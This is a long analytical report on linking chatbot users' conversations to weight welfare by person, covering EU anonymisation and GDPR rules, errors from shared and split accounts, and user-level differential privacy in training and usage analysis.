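The EDPB offers three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere.
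- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from the data, beyond what general knowledge would support.

Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis but may still be anonymous, because the legal test is whether the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice. Anthropic assesses the results it releases against the same criteria.

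Linking makes the first criterion harder to meet because the EDPB defines a record as everything in the data that is known to relate to the same individual. Ten unlinked conversations are ten short records, but linking them creates one long record, which is more likely to be unique. The EDPB gives a similar example in which an app developer removes names from location data and joins each user's positions into a 24-hour track. One user's track shows the same residential building every night and the same office building every weekday, so anyone who sees it can work out where that user lives and works.

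How much a developer can link without losing anonymity depends on what it keeps in each record. The table applies the draft criteria to four kinds of record, assuming the developer removes names and account codes before anyone else sees the records.

| What the record holds about one person | Likely status | Enough to calculate the person-level value? |
|---|---|---|
| The text of every conversation | Personal, because the text is unique and often describes the writer | Yes, after scoring |
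| The exact time and score of every conversation | Probably personal, because few people share a pattern of activity | Yes |
| An average score, rounded to a whole number | Possibly anonymous, if many people share each value | Yes, approximately |
| An average score with sex, year of birth and postcode | Probably personal, because others hold the same details | Yes, with a clue to overall standing |

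The third row is the most useful to a developer. The person-level value depends only on how many people have each average score, so the developer doesn't have to keep records of who they are, what they wrote or when. The EDPB gives answers to an opinion survey without demographic details as an example of data likely to meet the No Linkage criterion. A table of these counts is similar, because nobody outside the company has a second list of the scores to match it with.

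Aggregate figures can reveal something about individuals if the group is small. The EDPB describes a manager who receives only the totals of an "anonymous" staff survey. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above three out of five, the manager knows that everyone on the team is critical. A table of average scores for a small village could reveal its residents' experiences in the same way. The developer needs information about people's standing to set the weights, but adding it makes anonymity harder to keep for this reason.

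A developer cannot make coded histories anonymous by promising not to use the codes. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, because motives can change and identification can happen by accident. It also says a contractual ban on re-identification should only supplement technical measures. Deleting the codes may not be enough either. If a user mentions the same unusual illness and the same employer in two conversations, a reader may be able to link them. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such matching cheaper.

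These criteria are still provisional. The public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) noted that EU-level talks on the GDPR were also under way and had touched on the concept of personal data.

### Does the law forbid linking?

When a linked record counts as personal data, the developer may still use it if it meets certain conditions. Some of those conditions depend on who holds the codes.

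The EU's highest court dealt with that question in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several of the people affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them their data would go to a third party.

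According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymous data are not personal data for every person in every case, because a recipient without the key may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organization collecting the data can identify them at that time. The Single Resolution Board could identify the people whose comments it sent to Deloitte, so it had to tell them about the transfer whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the court's reasoning to the GDPR.

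A chatbot developer with account codes is in the same position as the SRB. If it gave coded histories to an independent university, they might be anonymous for the university but would remain personal data for the developer. If it hired a contractor to analyze the histories on its behalf, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for the contractor too.

If another firm builds a product on the developer's model and the developer processes that firm's messages only on the firm's behalf, the EDPB uses the firm's perspective to judge whether the messages are personal data. They can therefore be personal data in the developer's hands even if the developer doesn't know who wrote them. The firm also decides what the messages are used for, so the developer would need its agreement before using them for a welfare-weighted evaluation.

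Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for using personal data that it controls itself, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that users' rights do not override. It must also tell users what it does with their data. The EDPB notes that these duties also cover anonymizing data, so a developer needs a legal basis for calculating each person's average even if it publishes only an anonymous table.

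Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a developer must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not reuse them in an incompatible way. Reuse for statistics counts as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, and the recitals describe statistics as aggregate results that are not used to support decisions about any particular person. Comparing two updates by their person-level values plausibly fits that description, but moving one user up a queue because her linked history suggests that she is struggling does not. The developer would need another justification for that, and could not claim that its data were anonymous, because it would be keeping the record to treat a specific person differently.

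Data minimization limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A developer whose stated purpose is to measure how well it serves each person has to link conversations in some form, because it cannot measure this from an unlinked log. Although minimization is often thought to rule out linking, in this case it only affects how the developer should do it. The developer can replace the text with scores, average the scores for each account and delete the intermediate records.

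The right to erasure lets people require a company to delete their personal data in certain circumstances. It also gives a developer a reason to keep the codes that link records to a user, since without them it may be unable to find the records that the user wants removed. Once the developer has combined a user's score with thousands of others in an anonymous table, the table itself is not personal data.

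The strictest rules concern sensitive subjects. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and some other matters unless an exception applies, and people discuss all of these with chatbots. The EDPB cites a judgment that a mixed dataset counts as sensitive in full when a company cannot process its parts separately. A developer therefore needs an exception to link full transcripts. If it separates the scores from the text, it may find the linking easier to justify, but it must still justify having a classifier read the transcripts to produce the scores.

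These rules are European, and developers elsewhere may face looser or stricter ones. None of them completely bans linking a user's conversations to measure welfare, but they may prohibit it for particular data or for a developer that has not told its users about it.

### Which barriers a developer could remove

The obstacles differ in how much a developer could do about them in future.

| Obstacle | Kind | What would remove it for future data |
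|---|---|---|
| Chats separated from their accounts | Technical | Keeping a code until each account's average is ready |
| Chats that users have deleted | Legal at first, technical once they are gone | Nothing, unless the developer has already added their scores to an anonymous total |
| Users of another company's product | Technical, and often legal | That company's cooperation |
| Reuse of coded histories for a new purpose | Legal | A legal basis, notice to users and safeguards |
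| Users who have opted out of model improvement | Chosen by the user | Separate consent |
| Fresh random samples and no research over time | Chosen by the developer | Sampling by user |

Most of the technical barriers for consumer products began as developers' choices. If a developer separates conversations from accounts before calculating each account's average score, it cannot reconnect them later. It could instead calculate the averages inside the secure system, add them to a table of totals and then delete the codes that link each account's conversations. This protects users nearly as well, but the developer can't recalculate the table for past users if it later decides that its scores were wrong or that a person's worst conversation matters more than the average.

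## What goes wrong when an account is not one person?

A developer that keeps its account codes until it has calculated averages gets one average per account, but person-level weighting requires one per person. Merging occurs when several people, such as a family, a school class or an office, share an account. Splitting occurs when one person appears under several identifiers, for example because she has two email addresses, uses a phone and a laptop without logging in, or clears her cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a browser. Better record-keeping doesn't fix either error, because the developer never knew who was typing.

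Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge splitting in a footnote to their count of ChatGPT's users, where they expect the number of accounts to "somewhat exceed" the number of people. They count logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, so they can count someone twice in the same week if she clears her cookies or uses two devices without logging in. They do not estimate in the footnote how often this happens or mention accounts that several people share.

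Shared accounts make the count of users too low and duplicate accounts make it too high, so a plausible total is little evidence that each account is one person. If Ana and Ben share a login and Carla has two, there are three people and three accounts. The total is correct, but no account holds the complete record of just one person.

### Merging hides the worse-off person

Suppose two people use one account equally often. One person's conversations average 1 and the other's average 9, so the account averages 5. It looks moderately well served, which hides how poorly the first person is served. The developer gives both people a priority weight of 0.22, the slope of the square root at 5. The correct weights are 0.50 for the worse-off person and 0.17 for the other.

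This can reverse a decision. Update A would raise the worse-off person from 1 to 2, and update B would raise the other from 9 to 11. A would increase the sum of the square roots of their welfare by 0.41 and B would increase it by 0.32, so A is better. But the account's average would rise from 5 to 5.5 under A and to 6 under B. The square root of that average would rise by 0.11 under A and 0.21 under B, so the developer picks B. Within a shared account, the developer always picks the update with the larger total gain, as it would if it gave no priority to the worse-off person.

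A stronger transform does not help. With −1/w, the person at welfare 1 should get 81 times the weight of the person at welfare 9, but both get the weight for someone at 5, which is 4% of what the worse-off person should get.

People who share an account also count for less if the developer treats them as one user. A one-point gain for either person raises the account's average by only half a point, so the gain is worth 0.11, less than even the better-off person's gain should count for. If thirty pupils use their teacher's login equally, a one-point gain for one pupil raises the average by a thirtieth of a point. A developer that knew how many people used each account could correct this undercount, but it would still not know which of them was badly served.

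### Splitting makes one person look like two unequal people

Suppose Carla uses a chatbot equally often on her phone and her laptop, without logging in on either. Her phone conversations all score 1, perhaps because she dictates them in a noisy workshop, and her laptop conversations all score 9. Her average is 5, but the log lists her as two users with averages of 1 and 9. The developer therefore mistakes the variation in her experience for inequality between two people, and values her experience at 2.00 instead of 2.24.

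The developer may then help the wrong person. Dan has one account and averages 4, so he is slightly worse served than Carla, who averages 5 overall. One update would raise Carla's phone conversations from 1 to 2, and another would raise Dan's average from 4 to 5. Calculated from the log's records, the improvement on Carla's phone is worth 0.41 and Dan's is worth 0.24. But Carla's true average would rise only to 5.5, which is worth 0.11, so the developer should choose the update that helps Dan.

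If every conversation got a new cookie, each would look like a separate user, and a developer would be weighting conversations while believing it was weighting people.

### How many identifiers one person can have

Companies count cookies because they can't match every cookie to its owner, so few of them can measure splitting. Facebook was an exception. *People and Cookies* (Coey and Bailey, 2016) used records from Atlas, a Facebook service that placed advertisements on other websites. Atlas cookies carried a scrambled version of the Facebook identifier of anyone who had signed in to Facebook on that browser. In July 2015, slightly over half of these people had more than one cookie, and over 10% had more than ten. These figures are undercounts, because some people never sign in to Facebook on some of their devices.

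Cookies are distributed even more unevenly. People with a single cookie made up nearly half of the population but held only about 15% of the cookies, while people with eight or more held about half. A developer that averaged over cookies would give nearly half of its users about 15% of the weight.

These figures are more than ten years old, and browsers have since restricted cookies that track people across websites. They are also a poor guide to logged-in use, because a person who always logs in to the same account has one identifier across all her devices. For logged-out use, they show that splitting can be too large to ignore.

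### How splitting distorts the measured effect of an update

Before a developer can weight the benefits of an update, it has to measure them, usually by giving the update to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. If it can recognize only browsers, one person may get the new version on her phone and the old one on her laptop.

Coey and Bailey modeled how having several cookies per person affects advertising experiments. In their model, a person's behavior depends on how many of her cookies the experimenter assigns to see the ad, and she behaves the same way on all of them. Someone with one cookie in each group therefore makes the treated and untreated groups look more alike than they should. If each additional treated cookie has the same positive effect, the comparison understates the effect on a person by a factor equal to the number of cookies per person. In simulations that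 used the 2015 cookie counts and data from two real campaigns, the cookie-level test found 30.4% of the person-level effect. It also needed two to three times as many people to be equally precise.

Whether a chatbot experiment suffers this dilution depends on what the developer measures. A score for a single interaction depends mostly on the version that produced the answer, so comparing scores should be roughly right even when one person uses both versions. Outcomes that build up over time, such as passing a course or getting out of debt, reflect everything a person received on all her devices, so using both versions dilutes the measured difference. These outcomes are closer to what a prioritarian cares about than interaction scores are.

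Splitting one person's activity across several accounts can make an effect look larger than it is, so a developer cannot assume that its estimates are cautious. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2022) gives an example in which one consumer sees two advertisements and another sees four, but each makes one purchase, so advertising has no effect. Each consumer has a desktop computer and a phone, and a researcher mistakes the four devices for four people. If both consumers buy on their desktops, the researcher estimates that each advertisement adds 0.4 purchases when they see most of the advertisements on their desktops, and −0.4 when they see most of them on their phones.

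Lin and Misra trace the bias in a linear model to three sources:

- Split outcomes: each record holds only part of what a person bought, which pulls the estimate towards zero.
- Split exposures: the desktop record omits advertisements that the person saw on her phone, although they may have led to the purchase. The direction of this error depends on whether people who see many advertisements on one device also see many on the other.
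- False correlation between the two: people tend to see more advertisements and buy more on whichever device they use most, which makes advertising look effective. An advertisement may also just move a purchase from one device to another.

Only the pull towards zero has a known direction. The other two effects can push the estimate either way and can outweigh it. Neither collecting more data nor assigning exposure at random is enough to remove the bias. In one of Lin and Misra's numerical cases, advertising has a positive effect and exposure is random, but the first device gets three advertisements on average and the second gets one. If more than seven-eighths of purchases happen on the first device, the estimate is too high. If fewer than three-eighths do, advertising appears to reduce sales.

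Lin and Misra also measured the bias in 391,195 observations from an online retailer of durable goods. A vendor had already matched each customer's devices, so they could split the records by device and compare the results. Splitting inflated the estimated effect of search advertisements by 40%, social media advertisements by 50% and display advertisements by 88%. This error is in the opposite direction from Coey and Bailey's. Splitting also tripled the number of apparent customers, which narrowed the margins of error. Because the retailer had not assigned the advertisements at random, the data do not show what the advertisements caused, but the comparison does show how much splitting alone can change an estimate.

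A chatbot developer could make the same mistake when it studies whether a feature helps people. Heavy users of a phone app may use the feature more and also report more successes in the app, so the feature will look useful in records split by device even if it does nothing.

### Three ways to correct for splitting

Companies usually try to fix this by linking the identifiers. They exchange login details or match records with similar characteristics, but they rarely find every match. Lin and Misra cite an industry estimate that one common method, cookie syncing, matches at most 60% of split records. In their simulations, estimates from half-linked data were often further from the truth than estimates from unlinked data, and sometimes erred in the opposite direction. A developer that links only the users who log in should therefore not assume it has reduced the bias.

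Another remedy, for experiments, is to multiply the estimate by the number of identifiers per person. This works if the developer randomizes treatment fully and equally across devices, and if the device on which people act does not depend on their assigned treatment. Lin and Misra recommend it only for the effect of being assigned a treatment, because the effect of receiving it depends on how much people use each device. Where people have different numbers of identifiers, the method also gives more weight to those with more.

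Lin and Misra propose stratified aggregation, which works without linking each person's records. The researcher pools all records with the same postcode, gender, age and education, so that every record of a given person falls into the same group, and then compares groups. The method removes the bias but gives less precise estimates, and it works less well when the recorded characteristics contain errors. Lin and Misra tested it on the retailer's customers with made-up demographic details, because the real data had none, so the test does not show how well the method handles the errors in real records.

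Stratified aggregation is a good way to estimate the average effect of an update but a bad way to set priority weights. It handles the problem of one person being split across several accounts by deliberately merging people into groups. In a linear model, group averages are enough to recover the effect. But a developer who applies the square root to a group's average makes the same error as with a shared account, because the average hides the group's badly served members.

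### Are the people who share worse off?

Merging the people who share an account would hide those who are badly served even if sharing were equally common at every level of welfare. The evidence on phones suggests that sharing is more common among the poor, so merging probably hides them disproportionately.

*The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025), by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, found that 35% of women in Pakistan who used mobile internet did so only on someone else's phone, compared with 6% of men. In India the figures were 18% and 7%. Pakistan's figures fell to 28% of women and 4% of men in GSMA's survey the next year, according to Hussain (2026), in *Pakistan’s mobile internet gender gap falls to 8%*. In the same survey, 29% of female users said that having to share a phone limited how much they used the internet.

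Most of the borrowers in India and Pakistan own no phone. GSMA describes people without phones as typically the most underserved, including people with low incomes, little literacy or a disability, and people in rural areas. Borrowers may be better off than that description implies, since they at least get online. IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organization, says cost is one reason for sharing, because many households can afford only one smartphone. It also cites a 2023 report in which women made up 77% of the people who shared devices in India.

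Sharing is far from universal among poorer users. GSMA found that in every country it surveyed, the vast majority of mobile internet users had their own internet-enabled phone. Better-off people share accounts too, for example when colleagues split the price of a subscription.

These figures are also for phones rather than chatbot accounts. A woman who borrows her brother's phone may log in to her own account, and two people with separate phones may share one login. The surveys show where sharing is likely, but not how many people use each ChatGPT account.

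Borrowers who use the owner's account probably contribute few of its conversations. Hussain reports that in Pakistan, 94% of female mobile internet users with their own internet-enabled phone went online every day, compared with 48% of those without one. Suppose the owner has nine conversations for every one of the borrower's, and the owner's each score 9 while the borrower's score 1. The account averages 8.2, so the developer gives the borrower a priority weight of 0.17, about a third of what she should have. A one-point gain in her conversations also raises the account's average by only a tenth of a point.

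Some borrowers' conversations may be missing from the average. Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women*, interviewed women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about privacy on phones that relatives borrowed or inspected. The women locked their phones and apps, deleted content, used private modes or avoided some uses altogether. If a woman deletes a conversation, her experience may be missing from the log. Each time she opens a private browser window without logging in, she gets a new cookie and looks like a new user. The same woman can therefore be counted as one user with her husband when they share an account, and as several users when she browses privately.

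Merging and splitting may both reduce the weight given to worse-off people. People with several devices are more likely to be counted more than once when they don't log in, and they are probably richer on average, although Coey and Bailey did not compare cookie counts by income. People who share one phone may each count as a fraction of a person.

### Separating the people behind one account

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, have long faced the same problem, because a family's streaming account mixes several people's tastes. One approach divides the account's history into sessions, describes each by its content, time and device, and groups similar sessions. The system then treats each group as a person and assigns each new session to the group it most resembles.

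Another way to detect a shared account is to look at its ratings. The system represents each film as a list of features and each person as a list of tastes, and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If an account gives some cartoons five stars and very similar cartoons one star, no single list of tastes will fit. If two lists fit much better, the account probably has two users. Some recommenders instead offer a mix of films that covers all the tastes in the account, without working out how many people use it.

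These methods are less reliable for conversations. One person may write formal emails in the morning and ask about a child's rash at night, and a program could easily mistake her for two people. The developer must also keep interaction scores out of the grouping. If the program separates conversations that score 1 from those that score 9, it will identify one badly served person and one well served person, even when the same person wrote them all.

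Separating the people who share a login also takes away some of their privacy, because until then nobody can be sure from the log who asked about debt, contraception or divorce. Under the European draft guidelines on anonymisation, the developer would also be creating personal data about someone who may never have opened an account or read its terms. The developer would owe her an explanation, but it may have no way to contact her except through the account, where the phone's owner could read the message.

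The danger within the household may be greater. GSMA notes that women may not feel comfortable using a maternal health app on a shared phone. If a chatbot greeted each family member differently or sorted their histories into profiles, it could show a husband which questions his wife had asked. With optional profiles, the chatbot wouldn't have to guess who was using the phone, but a woman whose relatives inspect it may not be able to use a profile freely.

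A developer can compare two updates without separating every shared account. If it already tests updates on a panel of volunteers, it could add a few hundred households that share accounts and ask each member to mark their own conversations. That would show how far account averages misstate each update's value for people who share, and the developer could adjust its overall comparison without finding out who asked what in any other household.

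## Does user-level differential privacy rule out welfare weights?

Once a developer has grouped conversations by account, it may want to promise that nothing it publishes, and no model it trains, will reveal much about any one user. User-level differential privacy is the strictest common form of that promise. It allows welfare weights, but the developer must cap the weight any one person can have and add random noise in proportion to that cap. The noise hardly matters in a group of thousands, but it can overwhelm the result in a group of fifty.

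### One record or one user

Differential privacy compares two datasets that are identical except for one unit of data. An algorithm is differentially private if every result is almost equally likely with either dataset. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the usual definition. For an algorithm A, any two such datasets D and D′, and any set S of possible outputs:

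Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for results that break the limit ε sets. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that has a 10% chance without Ana's data can have at most a 27% chance with it, plus δ. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formula alone guarantees very little.

The answer depends on what counts as one unit. Record-level privacy compares datasets that differ by a single record, such as one conversation or email, while user-level privacy compares datasets that differ by everything one user contributed. Chua and colleagues worked with 240,173 Enron emails, where the median sender had two emails and the busiest had 5,049. By the standard rule, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for someone with k records. If each email has an ε of 0.1, the median sender has an ε of 0.2 and the busiest has about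 505, which is practically no protection.

A developer that can see only accounts can guarantee differential privacy only for each account, not for each person. Carla, who appears in the log under two identifiers, gets a weaker guarantee of 2ε instead of ε, while two people who share a login share one guarantee.

### How much noise a weight needs

The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most that one user's data could change the result. A common method adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution centered on zero, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. About 37% of draws are further from zero than the scale, and about 5% are further than three times the scale.

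Suppose each user has a score between 0 and 1. The developer multiplies each score by a priority weight of at most w, adds up the products and divides by a fixed number n, the size of the group. If each weight depends only on that user's own data, then changing one user's data moves the result by at most w/n, so the noise has scale w/(nε). At ε = 1:

| Users in the group | Noise scale with equal weights (w = 1) | Noise scale with weights up to 10 |
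|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The larger group can easily tolerate weights of up to 10. For the group of 50, the answer depends on how the weights are spread, because the largest permitted weight determines the noise while the average weight determines the size of the effect the developer is trying to measure. If all 50 users had a weight of 10, the effect and the noise would both be ten times larger, and weighting would make the effect no harder to detect. If the average weight is only 2, because few users are badly off enough to get the maximum, an update that raises every score by 0.1 raises the weighted result by 0.2, which is no bigger than the scale of the noise. With equal weights, the same update raises the result by 0.1, which is five times the scale of the smaller noise in that case.

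The calculation relies on two conditions, one of which is that a user's weight depends only on her own data. Priority weights meet this condition, but weights based on rank do not, because one very badly-off newcomer changes the rank of many others and the developer has to bound all of those changes together.

The other condition is that n is fixed in advance. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) requires the same of any number used as a denominator. If the size of the group is itself private, the developer has to release it with noise too, which uses part of the privacy budget, the total ε the developer allows. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate releases add up, so a developer that published a result at ε = 1 every week would have used 52 by the end of the year.

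### Why a logarithm needs a floor

The calculation so far used weights that the developer had already capped, but a concave transform applied directly to each person's average score may have no cap. The logarithm, for example, is 0 at a score of 1, about −4.6 at 0.01 and about −13.8 at a millionth, and it keeps falling without limit as the score approaches 0. One user whose average fell from 1 towards 0 could therefore move the total by any amount, and no finite amount of Laplace noise would hide her.

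The developer can fix this by setting a floor, for example by treating every average below 0.01 as 0.01. Changing one user's data then moves the sum of the logarithms by at most 4.6. The function −1/w needs a floor for the same reason, but the square root doesn't, because its values stay between 0 and 1, even though its slope near zero has no upper limit.

The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy for 50 users at ε = 1 with a floor of 0.01, assuming every user's true average is 0.5. The last column gives the average everyone would appear to have if the noise lowered the result by exactly its scale.

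| Transform | Most that one user can change the sum | Noise scale | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Square root | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.47 |
| Logarithm | 4.6 | 0.092 | 0.46 |
| −1/w | 99 | 1.98 | 0.25 |

Mild priority adds almost no extra error here. Under strong priority, the noise can, depending on its direction, make the system appear to be failing a moderately well-served group or hide a real failure.

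The floor also removes priority from the people who should have the most. If an update raises someone's average from 0.002 to 0.009, both values count as 0.01, so the developer's formula gives that gain no value. Adding a small constant to every average before taking the logarithm is better, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* includes such a constant in its welfare function. With a constant of 0.01, a gain at an average of zero counts for about a hundred times as much as a gain at an average of 1. Gains at the lowest averages then always count, but their extra weight still has a maximum.

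Under user-level differential privacy, a developer cannot exactly implement the view that priority should grow without limit. The developer can choose the maximum priority, but a higher maximum requires more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

### How private training limits each user's influence

A developer trains a model through many small adjustments. For each batch of data it calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the adjustment that would most improve the model on that batch. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, describe a version of this procedure that protects whole users. At each step, the developer:

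1. picks a random set of users, giving every user the same chance
2. takes up to a fixed number of examples from each of them and averages the gradients, so that each user supplies one gradient
3. shortens any user's gradient that is longer than a limit C to length C, which researchers call clipping
4. adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the expected number of users
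5. adjusts the model by the result

No user can change the sum in step 4 by more than C, so noise of about that size can hide whether any particular user was included. Choosing users at random in step 1 strengthens the privacy guarantee because an outsider cannot tell who was chosen.

To carry out steps 1 and 2, the developer must know which examples belong to the same user. Stripping identifiers from the logs beforehand therefore makes user-level privacy impossible, even though it looks like a privacy measure. Razeghi tested user-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which carry a stable code for each reviewer. For a set of consumer complaints, he could offer only record-level protection, because nothing in the records connected two complaints from the same person. As with account averages, a developer can delete the codes once training ends.

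The cap on influence partly helps person-level weighting. A user with 91 conversations and a user with one each supply a single averaged gradient, so most of the volume effect disappears. How much disappears depends on the design. Razeghi instead adds up each user's contributions and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed bound. With a bound of 5, the user with 91 conversations can still count five times as much as the user with one.

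Priority weights fit naturally into step 2. If a user's average score is a and the transform is g, the user's priority weight is the slope of g at a. The gradient of g(a) is this weight multiplied by the gradient of the average score, so the developer could multiply each user's averaged gradient by that user's weight.

If the developer applies welfare weights before clipping, clipping undoes part of the weighting. Suppose the clipping limit C is 1 and a badly-off user has a weight of 10. If her gradient has length 0.5, weighting increases it to 5 and clipping reduces it to 1, so her effective weight is 2. If her gradient already had length 1, she gets no extra weight. The developer could apply the weights after clipping instead, but then she can change the sum by up to 10C, and the noise has to be ten times larger for the same privacy guarantee. Dividing everyone's weights by ten does not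 help, because it returns the noise to its original size but also makes ordinary users' contributions ten times smaller.

A developer that wants strong priority will usually do better to apply it when evaluating a model than when training one, because training requires adding noise to every number in the gradient, while an evaluation requires adding it to only one. Ganesh and Charles (2025) warn in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that the burden on training gets worse as models get larger.

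### What private training has cost so far

None of these experiments applied welfare weights, so their results measure only the performance lost to the privacy guarantee. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on two datasets. One held 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. The other held 708,241 news articles, and the 8,759 websites that published them were treated as the users. Fine-tuning with user-level privacy gave a better model than no fine-tuning in every setting they tried.

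They also compared sampling by user, the procedure above, with an alternative that caps the number of examples from each user at the start, then trains on single examples and adds enough noise to protect all of a user's examples together. The best cap was close to the median number of examples per user, so most of what heavy users contributed was discarded. Sampling by user did at least as well in all settings on Stack Overflow and better in many settings on the news articles. The two accounts of this work differ on the results under strict privacy. The 2024 paper found sampling by user clearly ahead, whereas Ganesh and Charles list strict privacy among the cases where the alternative did better on the news articles.

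The ε values reported in that work are less reliable than they look. Charles and colleagues shuffled the data for speed instead of sampling it at random, and they caution against using guarantees calculated this way to describe the protection of real sensitive data. For the news articles, they also calculated privacy as if the dataset had ten times as many websites as it did.

Chua and colleagues measured the loss of quality with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails and on summaries of books. In the second dataset the protected unit was a book. With ten records per unit and sampling by user, they got these results:

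| Privacy | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| ε = 8 | 29.9 | 27.0 |
| ε = 3 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| ε = 1 | 34.0 | 27.4 |

Most of the loss occurs between no noise and ε = 8. Tightening the guarantee to ε = 1 makes it far stronger in theory, but the extra loss is less than half the initial loss on the emails and very small on the summaries. Both teams used models far smaller than the chatbots of 2026, so the figures are a poor forecast of what a large developer would lose today.

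### Private learning from people's preferences

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies user-level privacy to the stage of training where people compare pairs of answers. Its guarantee covers only which answer each person preferred. The paper treats the prompts and answers as public, which suits hired annotators but not users typing about their own debts.

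The simplest way to protect a choice is to record the opposite one some of the time. This method works badly for people who make many choices. If a user makes 50 comparisons and the total ε is 8, each comparison can use only 0.16, and it then records the true choice 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Zhang and colleagues instead average each user's gradients and check whether the averages lie close together. If they do, the algorithm drops the outliers and needs much less noise to protect the rest. They tested this on a summarization task with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each, using GPT-4 as the judge. At ε = 8, the trained model beat the version without preference training 63% of the time. At ε = 3 it won only 39% of the time, so training on the noisy feedback had made it worse.

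Dropping outliers is a serious problem for a developer that wants to help the worst off. In this method, a user whose gradient is not close to those of at least half the sampled users has no influence on that step. If people in hardship want something different from what most users want, the algorithm may drop them, and giving them a higher priority weight would then have no effect. The method may also fail because users' gradients vary too much. Chua and colleagues tried an earlier algorithm built on the same idea. It could reduce noise only if the spread of users' gradients was less than a tenth of the clipping limit, but in their data the spread was about as large as the limit.

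### Google's Urania protects conversations

Training is one use of logs, and learning what people do with a chatbot is another. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a differentially private counterpart to Anthropic's Clio tool. Their software:

- turns each conversation into a list of numbers and finds the centers of clusters with a private algorithm
- skips any cluster whose size, after noise, falls below a threshold
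- picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation and adds noise to the keyword counts
- gives only the most frequent keywords to a language model, which writes a summary of the cluster

The last step needs no further noise. Nothing that anyone computes from a private result alone can weaken the guarantee, a property called post-processing.

Knop and Liu's (2025) introduction to the system for a general audience, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describes ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions". The technical paper defines the guarantee more narrowly, for adding or removing one conversation, and lists protection for all of a user's conversations as an open problem. Razeghi explains that this is hard because a user with many conversations can shift the clusters themselves as well as the counts in several of them,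 so the developer has to limit her influence at each stage.

Google has used the system on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The protected unit was again a single conversation, but the total ε was at most 0.04, which is very strict. By the rule for groups of records, someone with 50 conversations in the data would have a guarantee of ε = 2, which is still stronger than most of the user-level training results above. A strict record-level guarantee can therefore give moderate users decent protection, though it sets no fixed limit on the privacy loss of heavy users.

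*CALLIOPE* (2026), a system for the same purpose that doesn't use the numerical representations, also protects individual documents and leaves user-level protection to later work. Razeghi does provide user-level protection, by fixing the list of topics before looking at the data and capping each user's total contribution.

Charles and colleagues cite Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, as an example of user-level protection in a product. Google trained Gboard's language models by federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update from the data it holds and sends only the update. The data are already grouped by device, so nobody has to link records in a central log.

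### Small groups lose the most

The noise needed to protect one person is the same size whether she is one of 50 or one of 10,000, but it is much larger relative to the smaller group's total. That alone makes private results less accurate for small groups, whatever the developer intends.

Liu and colleagues found signs of a further loss when they measured what share of the topics in non-private summaries also appeared in Urania's. Coverage was 0.91 with no privacy, 0.72 at their weakest privacy setting, 0.46 at the next and 0.08 at the strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation. Their test could not show which kinds, so it is not evidence that the missing conversations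 are those of badly-off people. They attribute much of the decline to their clustering algorithm, and a better one might reduce it.

Language models acting as judges preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones in 62–70% of comparisons, even though whole topics had dropped out. A developer that looked only at such ratings of overall quality could conclude that privacy had not made the summaries worse.

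Clipping in training can widen the gap. A model usually makes larger errors on kinds of text it has rarely seen, and larger errors tend to produce longer gradients. A single limit on length then cuts most from the users whom the model serves worst, whose gradients a developer would most like to lengthen.

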